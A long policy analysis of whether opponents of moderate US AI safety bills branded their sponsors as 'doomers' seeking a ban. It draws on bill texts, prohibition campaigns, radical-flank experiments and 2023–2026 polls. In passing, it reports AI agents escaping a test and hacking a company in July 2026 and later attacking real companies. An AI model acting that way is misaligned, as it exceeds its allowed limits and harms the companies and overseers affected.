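Spicer's proposal could produce quite a strong law or a very weak one. The law would go further than SB 53 on external reviews if it made the accord's reviews compulsory and penalized companies that skipped them. But if it repeated the companies' promises and overrode the states' rules, developers would have fewer obligations than before.

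## Were authors of moderate bills treated as advocates of a ban?

Some opponents of moderate AI bills treated the sponsors as people who wanted AI banned. Most did not, and those who did usually only implied it. Tone is a poor guide to who made the accusation, because an opponent can call a bill stupid without mentioning a ban, or politely suggest that its sponsor wants one.

### Three kinds of attack

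A better guide is what the speaker claims about a ban.

- In strong merging, the speaker says that the author wants AI development banned or stopped.
- In weak merging, the speaker says that the bill is a step toward a ban, or that it serves people who want one.
- With no merging, the speaker attacks only the bill's cost, its wording or somebody's self-interest.

Only what the speaker said counts, not what a suspicious listener might infer. Some attacks are therefore unclear, such as those that tie a legislator to effective altruism without saying what effective altruists want.

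Opinion writers went further than lobbyists in 2024. Neil Chilson, a former Federal Trade Commission official, attacked SB 1047 together with a much stricter federal proposal in the Reason article *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI*. He quoted the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's aim to "shut down the development of frontier AI systems worldwide". He wrote that SB 1047 would deter new models, "which is perhaps the point", and that California would probably staff its new regulator with "AI doomers like those who wrote the bill".

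That August, in *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, Ball attributed the senator's persistence to his years of working with effective altruists on housing. Ball wrote that many effective altruists saw open-source AI as a threat to all life and wanted one laboratory or the government to control AI. Both men used the word "doomer" for the bill's backers, but Andreessen Horowitz (2024) did not in its letter to Wiener.

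| Date | Who attacked whom | Words used | Merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Marc Andreessen, on believers in AI risk | They want restrictions such as "a ban on AI development" | Strong |
| Mid-2024 | Neil Chilson in Reason, on SB 1047's authors | Deterring new models "is perhaps the point" | Strong, but hedged |
| August 2024 | Andreessen Horowitz, on SB 1047 | "It will hinder innovation and investment" | None |
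| August 2024 | Reason, on SB 1047's backers | Their movement "has pushed to pause AI research" | Weak |
| August 2024 | Ball, on Scott Wiener | "his stance on AI is the same as EA's" | Weak, and only about open models |
| October 2025 | David Sacks, on Anthropic | "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" | None |
| November 2025 | Josh Vlasto, on Alex Bores | A "catspaw" of effective altruism | Unclear |
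| December 2025 | President Trump, on Biden's AI order | An "attempt to paralyze this industry" | Strong |
| September 2026 | President Trump, on unnamed opponents | "a SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers" | Unclear |

These nine attacks are a selection, so the proportions mean little, but the setting does seem to matter. The strong cases come from an investor's essay, an opinion article and the opening paragraph of a presidential order, and none of those writers was asking a sponsor to change anything. Opponents who wanted amendments wrote about the bills' text. On Chamber of Progress' campaign page, for instance, the Foundation for American Innovation complains of "ostensibly reasonable measures within a chillingly vague enforcement regime". Local News Matters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024) found that opponents stressed what compliance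 would cost start-ups.

Nobody in the table says outright that Wiener or Bores wanted to ban AI. Chilson came closest, but he qualified the claim with "perhaps". In the 2026 primary, the super PAC sometimes accused Bores of almost the opposite. *Consider supporting Alex Bores*, a supporter's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says the group spent millions accusing him of "secretly working for the AI industry". That is the supporter's paraphrase, but it fits the advertisements about his time at Palantir.

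### What prohibition advocates ask for

The best-known prohibition advocates are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that superintelligent machines would kill everyone, and add, "We do not mean that as hyperbole." Chilson (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, replies that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, which he says they don't have. Yudkowsky and Soares propose a worldwide halt, enforced by controlling computer chips. They suggest banning anyone from owning more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring.

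Their colleagues Scher, Abecassis and others have drafted a treaty, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, that would halt dangerous AI advances while people go on using today's safe applications. The halt would last until developers could proceed without risking extinction, geopolitical instability or catastrophic misuse.

The narrower Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable and "strong public buy-in". Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* also names Prince Harry, Glenn Beck and the former national security adviser Susan Rice as signatories. Some signatories want other kinds of AI to advance quickly. The evangelical leader Johnnie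 Moore, for example, asked for rapid development of tools that cure diseases.

PauseAI, a protest group founded in 2023, wants a treaty to stop the training of the most powerful general AI systems until developers can build them safely and under democratic control. Evitable, which the machine-learning professor David Krueger founded in 2025, supports an "immediate indefinite international moratorium" on AI development. In October 2026 Krueger and several academic colleagues concluded that a worldwide pause was feasible. In the pause they described, chipmakers would stop producing chips that can train models and replace them with chips that can only run existing models.

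The newest campaign comes from YouTube creators with more than 300 million subscribers between them. "We demand one thing: slow down AI", they write in Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*. They also go further than a slowdown and join the call for nobody to build smarter-than-human AI until scientists agree that it is safe and the public consents, which makes them prohibition advocates. They want governments to track AI chips the way they track the ingredients of nuclear weapons, and the United States and China to slow down together under an international watchdog. One creator signed because AI agents had escaped a test and hacked a company in July 2026, another to protect the environment and a third to fight misinformation.

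No prominent American politician had called for an outright ban on superintelligence until September 2026, when Bernie Sanders proposed a permanent one, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). An opponent who called a legislator a prohibitionist in 2024 or 2025 was therefore attributing to that legislator a position that no leading politician had publicly taken.

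### How far the bills are from a ban

Under SB 53 or the amended RAISE Act, a company can train a model ten times larger than its last one if it publishes its safety framework and reports serious incidents. SB 1047 would also have required a safety plan before training, a way to shut the model down and a yearly audit. Evitable's moratorium would forbid the training run, and so would PauseAI's treaty if the model were among the most powerful. The Statement on Superintelligence would allow it unless the model counted as superintelligence, a threshold legislators would have to set.

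SB 1047 and the first version of the RAISE Act came closest to a prohibition in a clause that would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk. The Statement's signatories also want to hold AI back until it is safe. Under the bills, a developer would have judged the risk itself, though it might have had to defend that judgment in court, so a careful company could have complied by its own efforts. Under the Statement, nobody could go ahead until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public consented, which no company could bring about by itself.

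The AI researcher Stuart Russell, who signed the Statement, plays down this difference. In Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, he says that the Statement is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", but simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures. This understates a text that calls for "a prohibition". It also helps opponents, because if prohibition advocates describe their proposal as "safety measures", it is understandable that opponents take the term to mean a prohibition.

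### What the label gets right

Opponents who suspect a link between the bills and the bans have some evidence, including funding. Ball reports that the Center for AI Safety had received nearly $10 million from Open Philanthropy by the time Wiener asked it for help with SB 1047. Palladium says the foundation directed about $15 million to small AI policy organizations in 2024. Compact's *Misanthropic Altruism*, a hostile account, counts $1.25 billion from six grantmakers aligned with effective altruism in 2025. Such donors also fund malaria nets and other causes, so that total far exceeds spending on AI law.

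Moderates and radicals also share forums. Bores's supporter appealed to readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, and so did Jason Green-Lowe, head of the Center for AI Policy, when he needed donations to keep lobbying for a much stricter law than Bores's.

Organizations that support both kinds of measure are better evidence than shared donors or websites. The Future of Life Institute organized the 2023 pause letter and the 2025 Statement. Semafor's *The brewing storm over California's AI bill* reports that the institute's executive director, Anthony Aguirre, defended SB 1047, writing that people should not confuse technology companies' interests with the public's. The institute later registered its support for SB 53. Its *FLI launches multimillion dollar nationwide AI regulation campaign* (2026) announces a campaign for ordinary regulation to protect safety, privacy, jobs and health care,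 with six- or seven-figure spending in each of several states, including Iowa and Kentucky.

Much of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, which Bannon, Beck, Sanders and Ralph Nader supported in 2026, concerns human control and the accountability of companies, but it also calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that building it would be safe. Anyone who endorsed the whole declaration endorsed that conditional prohibition, even if they did so for its milder articles.

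The Center for AI Safety is the hardest case for people who defend SB 1047 as a purely moderate bill. Its lobbying arm, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, co-sponsored the bill in 2024. In 2025 the fund promoted a strategy of deterrence, nonproliferation and competition between nations in its *Statement on the Center for AI Safety's Superintelligence Strategy paper*. By the fall of 2026 the center had agreed to deliver Team Human's signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels. Reason hinted in 2024 that the center belonged to a movement for a pause, which fits the center's conduct in 2026 better than its conduct at the time.

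This may show what the center wanted all along, but plenty of people changed their minds in 2026. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that September that he had become convinced "over the last few months" that AI developers must slow down. McKay (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls for Pause in AI Development, Sort Of*, notes that none of Amodei's three steps, which include letting outside evaluators work inside AI companies, would slow development much by itself. The center went from calling for safety tests to calling for a slowdown as AI agents began attacking real companies, so it may simply have been responding to events.

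Some sponsors also held very pessimistic beliefs. Dan Hendrycks, who heads the center, has publicly put his p(doom) above 80%. Someone that worried would probably welcome stricter laws than SB 1047, and an opponent may reasonably ask him which ones. But his estimate isn't evidence of Wiener's views, and Wiener didn't need to share it to carry the bill.

The last piece of evidence is supporters' own argument that a government can't limit AI training unless it knows who is training what, and that reporting laws supply that knowledge. In 2023, the Center for AI Safety welcomed promises to test models and share information in *Leading AI Companies Join White House's Voluntary Commitment to Enhance AI Safety*, and hoped that they would "set the stage for binding" rules. The AI company employees behind *Pacing the Frontier*, who now number 1,386, want to build on existing efforts to monitor new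 models so that governments can slow development if necessary.

Reporting can be a step toward limits. But the same reports might show that models are safe enough to leave alone, and without them a government that later faced a real emergency would act more crudely. Opponents who fear limits can demand that any limit require a new legislative vote. SB 53 already works that way, since it gives California no power to order a stop in response to a worrying report.

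### A licensing bill that really could have stopped development

The Center for AI Policy, a small Washington lobbying group, published a model bill in April 2024. Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2024) offers it to members of Congress as a text to adapt, with permits, monitoring of chips, liability and emergency powers. The blogger thezvi, in *RTFB*, who supports regulation, went through it section by section. It sorts AI systems into four tiers:

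- Systems trained with fewer than 10^24 calculations would normally face no restrictions.
- Developers of systems above that threshold would register their training plans and test the systems every month. They would have to stop and report if a system scored 80% on any of certain tests.
- "High-concern" systems would need separate permits for the hardware, the training, possession of the model's weights, and deployment.
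- "Extremely high-concern" systems would face further conditions, which a new federal agency would write later.

The first threshold is a hundred times lower than SB 1047's. In the top tier, the agency would consider whether a developer had a mathematical proof that its system would behave as intended. Since nobody has such a proof for a modern AI model, thezvi concludes that developers would not be allowed to build or deploy these systems any time soon. The president could also declare an emergency lasting up to a year, seize model weights and impose a general moratorium.

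By its terms, the proposal would have required testing for middling systems and licenses for powerful ones, and it was very nearly a conditional ban on the most powerful, so an opponent could accurately have said that the center wanted to stop some AI development. Saying that it wanted to ban AI would have been wrong about nearly every system then in use, because the bill exempted existing systems and let most new ones go ahead.

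Chilson's criticisms of the bill were partly fair. He wrote that the agency would govern systems as harmless as weather forecasting. Green-Lowe, in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine*, answered that the bill explicitly exempted them. According to thezvi, a weather forecaster would qualify for a fast-track form of less than two pages, which is still a small burden. Chilson also said that the agency's head could act alone to shut down the frontier industry for six months. Green-Lowe put the limit at two months without the president's approval, which is still a long time for one official to close an industry.

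Green-Lowe's answer on open-source AI was weaker. Chilson had complained that developers would have to identify and track all their users. Green-Lowe replied that open-source projects would pay no application fees and that regulators would have to treat them fairly, but that did not address the tracking complaint. thezvi, who liked the bill, was franker about the problem than Green-Lowe, its author. Developers who publish a model's weights can't monitor its users, prevent modifications or switch it off, so he could not see how a high-concern open model could earn a permit.

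Chilson's argument about SB 1047 was much weaker than his argument about this bill. He wrote that California's Frontier Model Division could impose conditions on a research proposal or "block it entirely", but SB 1047 had no such approval step. He in effect attributed the federal proposal's permits to California's bill, then inferred from them that its authors wanted to deter new models.

Support for licensing also extended beyond people who feared extinction. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI openly advocated licensing powerful models in 2023. That year, the *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* from Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent body to license sophisticated models such as GPT-4. If everyone who favored licensing counted as a prohibitionist, Hawley and OpenAI's Sam Altman would too.

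No member of Congress had sponsored the center's bill when Chilson wrote. The center also backed smaller measures, including the Commerce Department's reporting rules, and the Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* presented a 2025 version of the bill as "critical testing requirements." That year Green-Lowe announced that the center's traditional donors would not pay for its operations and that it would close within 30 days without new money. The center did close. A few wealthy donors steering the whole movement toward a halt would probably not have let the group with one of the strictest bills in Washington run out of money.

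### Guilt by association

The donors' other grants make it hard to infer a group's aims from who funds it. Ball points out that Open Philanthropy had given about $5 million to campaigns for more housing, including $500,000 to a sponsor of one of Wiener's housing bills. This explains how Wiener knew effective altruists, but it does not show that they were the source of his views on housing or that he shared the aims of the strictest of them.

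The donors also funded AI companies. Palladium notes that Open Philanthropy directed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017 and that Jaan Tallinn was an early investor in DeepMind. The fact that groups lobbying for SB 1047 took money from these donors therefore doesn't show that they wanted to ban AI.

Sponsors of the moderate bills said they did not want to stop AI. In his July 2024 reply to critics, Wiener called safety and innovation "the dual goals" of SB 1047. Such statements are weak evidence on their own, because people who secretly favored a ban would say the same thing. The sponsors' concessions, which brought a ban no closer, are stronger evidence. Wiener followed SB 1047 with a weaker law that does not let California block a model, and Bores dropped audits from his bill after talking to developers.

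Many supporters of these bills had no connection to effective altruism. Actors backed SB 1047, and labor unions and Mothers Against Media Addiction backed SB 53. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), which campaigns against large technology companies, praised Bores and the RAISE Act and warned of chatbots "already claiming young people's lives". The New York Senate passed his bill almost unanimously, according to IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*, and it seems unlikely that nearly every state senator wanted a pause. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*, reports a campaign to win Republicans over to AI safeguards.

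Opponents could answer that a coalition's core members matter more than its outer members because the core drafts the bills. That is a good reason to read the drafts closely. In California, legislators, companies and the governor's experts all changed the text before anything became law, so the drafters' private hopes are a poor guide to what SB 53 does.

### "The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers"

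Ben Landau-Taylor, who studies industrial economics, put moderates and radicals under one name in Palladium in January 2025. He listed PauseAI with Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Center for AI Safety, Palisade Research, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and the Safe AI Forum as "AI Doomer lobbyists and activists". He apologized for the name, which he used because he had no other clear one, and he distinguished these groups from unions and from people worried about biased algorithms.

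His argument runs as follows.

1. The groups want heavy regulation in order to slow AI down, or else a complete halt, which most of them consider "desirable but impractical to achieve".
2. They think that delay would give society time to make wiser decisions.
3. American institutions are getting worse, and nobody knows when superintelligence will arrive, so a delay could just as easily move its arrival to a worse moment.
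4. If the groups convince Washington that AI is supremely powerful, the government will develop it for the military, as it has done with other important technologies.
5. They have made this mistake before. Their warnings inspired the founders of OpenAI, and their donors and recruits helped to build the leading laboratories.

The third and fourth steps are serious objections to a pause. A pause only provides time, and its advocates need to say who would use that time and how. The fear of a military takeover of AI also has some basis, since Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill directed officials to consider nationalization.

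The first step is a strong case of merging by the test above. Landau-Taylor says that most of the coalition would like a halt, but he quotes no statement of that view from Americans for Responsible Innovation or the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. He also undermines his own grouping by writing that the members "vehemently disagree" about policy. Some support required safety benchmarks, while others denounce them as "safetywashing" that makes dangerous models look safe. Some want export controls to keep the West ahead of China, while others want a treaty with China. By his account, they agree on little beyond slowing AI down somehow.

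He also assumes that people support regulation only to buy time. A law that makes a company test whether its model could help someone build biological weapons can be useful even if it delays nothing, because the company may find a problem and fix it. His doubts about delay therefore don't apply to SB 53, which doesn't limit how fast a company can release models.

His history is also a reason not to merge the two groups. Effective altruists funded OpenAI, recruited researchers for the laboratories and helped found Anthropic. If so many people in these circles chose to build AI, belonging to them is weak evidence that somebody wants it banned.

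### Moderates and ban advocates on each other

Moderates have often distanced themselves from the most frightening claims. Nathan Calvin told KQED that people could support SB 1047 without finding a machine takeover plausible. Compact reports that many effective altruists have stopped using the movement's name since Sam Bankman-Fried's downfall. Opponents can present this as concealment, but people also leave movements out of embarrassment.

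Some people who share the radicals' fears object to their timing. thezvi agreed with most of the Center for AI Policy's bill but thought its thresholds were too low and its liability rules probably too harsh, and that going "too far too fast will only backfire". Another reader of the bill, Jules Robins, had the opposite worry, that its checks on the agency might stop officials from being cautious enough. Some donors feared that open lobbying for strong laws would make AI safety a partisan issue, which helps explain why they didn't fund groups like the center.

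Ban advocates reply that modest measures don't address the danger they care about. Krueger (2026), in *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, argues that "all other efforts at resilience are meaningless if humanity goes extinct". They have a point about the laws that passed, since someone who expects the next model to kill everyone gains very little from SB 53.

Prohibition advocates can also say that moderation has not ended the opposition. Wiener removed the fine for negligence without harm, the perjury clause and the Frontier Model Division from SB 1047, and Newsom still vetoed it. On open models, thezvi saw no compromise that would satisfy Andreessen or Yann LeCun "and also do the job at hand". But moderates can point to two state laws, while prohibition advocates have no treaty and no American statute. Experiments on the radical flank effect are relevant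 to whether the radicals made those two laws easier or harder to pass.

The camps still rely on each other's support. Team Human accurately tells visitors to its page that more than 1,300 AI company employees have asked governments to make a slowdown possible. But the page also carries the demand "slow down AI", so a hurried reader could easily count all of them as supporters of a slowdown.

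## Did the label change opinion or policy?

The label "doomer" could lead an official to refuse to meet a safety group, or to drop a clause because of who suggested it. It might discourage an engineer from signing an open letter they agree with. It might also make voters worry less about AI, or trust a candidate less for wanting to regulate it.

Researchers can't identify any of these effects from whether bills passed. SB 53 became law where SB 1047 had failed, but it both placed lighter demands on companies and drew fewer insults, so comparing the two doesn't show whether the insults mattered. Opponents are also most likely to use the word against bills they badly want to stop, which would have been hard to pass anyway. Isolating the word's effect would require comparing people who had encountered it with similar people who hadn't.

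Nobody appears to have tested whether the label changed opinion or policy. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* mentions "doomer" as an example of name-calling but does not test its effect. It is also unclear how often the word appears in the news, on X or in Congress, and a count would only show how many people might have seen it.

Researchers could test the label's effect fairly easily by writing two versions of a story about an AI reporting bill, one of which quotes an opponent calling the sponsor a doomer. *Do Words Matter* (Testori and Bechtoldt, 2026) used a similar design to test whether neutral or negative news coverage of climate activists affected what readers would give up to support climate action. Until somebody runs such an experiment on "doomer", the closest evidence comes from other movements.

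### Do radicals help moderates?

People who want AI banned might make the sponsors of moderate bills look reasonable by comparison, or they might make everyone worried about AI look unreasonable. Sociologists call either result a radical flank effect.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments. In one, 1,116 people read about an animal rights group and then about a second, moderate group, whose description never changed. The researchers separately varied the first group's demands (better conditions on farms, or an end to all use of animals) and its tactics (peaceful marches, or blocking traffic and dousing meat trucks with blood). The other experiment, with 1,656 people, used the same design for the climate movement. The radical demand was to end all use of fossil fuels within a year,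 and the radical tactics included throwing stones at oil company employees' cars.

Radical tactics by the first group slightly increased support for the moderate group. Support rose from 5.01 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale in the animal rights experiment and from 69.3 to 73.2 out of 100 in the climate experiment, a gain of about a seventh of a standard deviation in each. The effect did not depend on whether participants were Republicans or Democrats.

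Radical demands made no significant difference to support for the moderates in either experiment, but they reduced support for the group that made them. Support for the first animal rights group was 4.46 when it wanted better farms and 2.53 when it wanted to end all use of animals.

These results give little support to the hope that Eliezer Yudkowsky makes Scott Wiener look moderate. Advocates of prohibition differ from the sponsors of moderate bills mainly in their demands. Most of them use ordinary tactics, such as writing books, drafting treaties and collecting signatures. If the results carry over to AI, calling for a worldwide halt would reduce support for the people who do so, but would neither help nor hurt SB 53 much.

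Activists have mostly used ordinary tactics, but Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reports that OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat purportedly made by an activist, who was said to be a senior member of the group Stop AI. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence. Moderates might gain by comparison with such an activist, but only if the public can tell them apart. OpenAI's Chris Lehane used a word that covers both when he blamed "doomers" for the attack on Sam Altman's home.

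Simpson and colleagues wrote that moderates could benefit less, or even be harmed, if opponents convince the public that the two factions are one group. They did not test this kind of merging. Their design also made the factions easy to distinguish, because participants read about two groups with different names in quick succession. Most Americans will hear about PauseAI and the sponsor of a state bill months apart, or not at all.

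An Austrian experiment comes closer to testing merging. *They're going too far* reports on 1,407 adults who read about a moderate climate group and a radical one. The radical group raised support for the moderates only when the moderates distanced themselves from the radicals' actions, not when they endorsed them. If an opponent could persuade people that Wiener endorsed a ban, he would presumably lose any such benefit. But an opponent's accusation is less convincing than a group's own endorsement, so merging probably has a weaker effect than endorsement did in the experiment.

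The Austrian result also suggests that moderates should say clearly where they disagree with prohibition advocates. An organization can't easily do this if it lobbies for reporting rules while collecting signatures for a prohibition.

These effects have also been studied outside experiments. In November 2022 the British group Just Stop Oil spent a week blocking the M25, the motorway around London. *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) analyzed a survey of the same 1,415 people before and after. According to Social Change Lab, which conducted the study, support for the more moderate Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. The more a person's awareness of Just Stop Oil rose, the more their support for Friends of the Earth tended to rise, by 0.09 points for each extra point of awareness, on a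 scale where average support was about 4.4.

This study was observational, and a United Nations climate conference took place during the same two weeks. The conference could also have raised support for Friends of the Earth, though it would not obviously explain why support rose most among people who had learned more about Just Stop Oil.

In the survey, greater awareness of Just Stop Oil was not associated with greater support for climate policies. The relationship was slightly negative, but not statistically significant. There were also weak signs that people who already felt distant from Friends of the Earth became less supportive of climate policies. These results are a warning for sponsors of AI bills, who need support for a law and not only affection for the group promoting it.

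### Do people avoid activists they agree with?

An insult can work by making people reluctant to associate with a policy's supporters, even if it doesn't change anyone's opinion of the policy. The psychologist Nadia Bashir and her colleagues studied this in 2013, and the University of Toronto's *Haters* describes three of their experiments.

In one study, 62 students read a profile of a woman or man presented as a stereotypical feminist, as an atypical feminist, or without any mention of feminism. They then rated how much they would like to be associated with that person. In another study, 89 students read an article about women's rights, supposedly written by one of these characters, and said what they intended to do about the issue. Those who thought a stereotypical feminist had written it were less motivated to act. The researchers repeated the work with 140 Americans, using an environmentalist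 instead of a feminist, and reached the same conclusion.

The samples are small, and the university's account gives no effect sizes, so the result is only suggestive. *The Ironic Impact of Activists*, a summary of the full five-part study, says that negative stereotypes made people less willing to affiliate with activists and to adopt the behavior they promoted.

If "doomer" works this way, it is most likely to affect technology workers, because they and their colleagues know the stereotype, but it would not affect voters who have never heard the word. An engineer could think incident reporting is sensible and still not want to be seen at a meeting about it.

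The limited evidence about technology workers points the other way. In the survey reported in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, 78% of 111 AI experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so the word had not made that worry disreputable among them. Answering a survey is easier than taking a public position, but more than 1,300 employees of AI companies have signed *Pacing the Frontier*. Nobody knows how many others agreed with it but did not sign.

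Researchers disagree about whether dislike of activists reduces support for their cause. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes studies of 178 Australian students and 511 British adults, in which extreme protests risked alienating people from the activists but did not reduce support for climate action. Joly also found that people disliked obstructive protests but did not significantly change their minds about the protesters' goals. The title of another paper, *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, states the opposite conclusion. If the first two sources are right, calling a bill's sponsor a doomer could ruin his reputation without making the bill less popular.

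### Do extinction stories distract from present harms?

Some critics think doomers' success does harm. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, of the German group AlgorithmWatch, argue in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (2025) that treating speculative disasters as calculable takes attention and resources away from the harm AI is doing now.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings about existential risk draw attention away from the harms AI already causes. They ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, others read about immediate harms such as bias, and others about benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The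 New York Times so that they would differ only in content. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, and some also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter.

Headlines about extinction raised people's rating of AI's ability to cause an existential disaster by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the February experiment, and by 0.25 in June. They did not consistently lower concern about present harms. In May, people who had read them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this fell just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. There was no such drop in the larger June experiment. In all groups, people thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

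So a legislator can talk about extinction without making voters forget about biased algorithms. But the experiments can't settle the complaint that extinction risk takes resources from problems like these, because a survey participant can worry about both at once, while a foundation has a fixed budget and a legislature has limited time. The experiments also measured responses to one set of headlines, not to years of coverage.

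If five headlines can move people's beliefs by a quarter of a point, as the same results suggest, then calling the people behind the warnings "doomers" has to overcome that effect. There were many headlines in 2026.

### American opinion, 2023 to 2026

Large majorities of Americans were uneasy about AI before any federal official wrote about "doomers". In August 2023, a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, which favors stricter rules, found that 76% of adults worried about extinction risks from AI and 82% thought the country should go slowly and deliberately with AI.

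Gallup (2026) found that Americans cooled toward AI in 2026 after two years of warming to it, with the sharpest change among young adults. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports a similar turn in Quinnipiac University's polls. In March 2026, 55% said that AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up 11 points from April 2025. David Sacks published his posts about doomers between those two polls, and opinion moved in the direction he was arguing against. That doesn't mean he caused the change, since most people have never read his posts.

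The polls on the pace of AI are harder to compare. In May 2026, 71% of respondents told YouGov that AI was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). In October, 64% told the AP-NORC Center that AI was developing "too fast", according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). The difference could come from the pollsters' methods, so it is not evidence that Trump's attacks in September calmed people.

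The best-known result came from a September Politico poll, in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reported it on September 16. Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. This number may be higher because being "concerned" about a threat is easier than calling the risk moderate. Quinnipiac's respondents were much more worried about people using AI to hurt others.

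Respondents to these questions did not give probabilities, so someone who sees a "moderate risk" might mean 2% or 40%. Still, most American adults now fit the loosest definition of "doomer".

Forlini writes that hostility to AI seems to have grown since the administration began its campaign against doomerism, and cites the Politico poll. A single poll can't show a trend, and this one was public two days after Trump called the danger a hoax, so many respondents may have answered before his post.

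Comparing the parties is a better way to look for the President's influence. An Economist/YouGov poll taken from September 18 to 21 found that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans thought the risks of AI were very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). Republicans may have followed Trump, or they may have been less worried all along. Early September answers to the same question, broken down by party, would help show which. Still, nearly three in ten Republicans chose the strongest description of the risk within a week of Trump calling it a hoax.

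More people supported moderate rules than were afraid of AI. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% favored independent safety standards for AI companies, including some who were not worried about human survival. If the label had led the public to equate moderate rules with a ban, support for standards should have fallen toward the much lower level one would expect for a ban. CBS News' September poll also suggests that people could tell limits from a ban, since respondents preferred slowing AI to stopping it.

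The November polls seem to contradict each other on whether any of this affected votes. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) also reports that a majority told exit pollsters that data centers were a top issue. But in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026), the founder of the Republican firm Cygnal says its survey put AI last, at 1%, among the things that drove people's votes.

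Both can be true if the pollsters asked different things. A voter can call AI a major factor along with prices, corruption and Trump, and then pick prices when asked which mattered most. The NBC question also combined AI with data centers, so it is weak evidence of how many voters had safety laws in mind.

### Why voters kept worrying

One reason the label did not stop the public from worrying about AI is that hardly anyone tried it on voters. *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) found that Leading the Future and Public First had spent more than $50 million in nearly 50 races on advertisements that largely avoided AI. The polls therefore can't show that "doomer" fails as a campaign message. They do show that the public kept worrying while officials and investors used the word, though people might have worried more without it.

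There are four other explanations for the public's mood, and they account for different parts of it.

- **Data centers** are what people fought about locally. In a Gallup survey from May, which Newsweek cites, seven in ten Americans opposed having an AI data center built in their own community. Noise and power bills explain why someone would vote against a building, but not why 63% see a risk to humanity.
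- **Jobs** worry people who have no data center nearby. Seven in ten expected AI to reduce jobs in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from March. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, told Mills that voters were angry less about any one use of AI than because the world seemed to be "spinning faster" and out of their control.
- **Distrust of technology companies** is older than the argument about doomers. The Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily connects the public's frustration to its experience of social media. But *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of seven countries, asked people how far they agreed that "AI requires regulation", and trust in technology firms did not significantly predict the answer. Seeing AI as a high risk did.
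- **The companies' own warnings** came from people whom the public could not easily dismiss as enemies of technology. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reads the Politico poll as a sign that most Americans believe what AI leaders tell them about the danger.

The companies' warnings best explain the fear of extinction. Unlike the other three explanations, they are about extinction, and experiments show that such stories can raise people's estimate of the danger. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) also notes that the Politico poll followed warnings from industry figures. But the 2023 poll found that 76% were already worried about extinction, so the warnings of September 2026 can't fully explain the fear. Data centers and jobs better explain the general hostility that hurt the industry in elections.

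Distrust may still matter in a way the seven-country study would not detect. A voter who distrusts Anthropic might want AI regulated for other reasons, and also ignore an AI investor who calls critics doomers.

### Effects that polls would miss

Even if the label failed with voters, it could have influenced the few hundred people who write and negotiate AI laws. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) notes that researchers have studied political elites less than the public or AI experts. Its surveys of local officials date from 2022 and 2023, before the White House took up the word, so a new round could at least show whether their views have changed.

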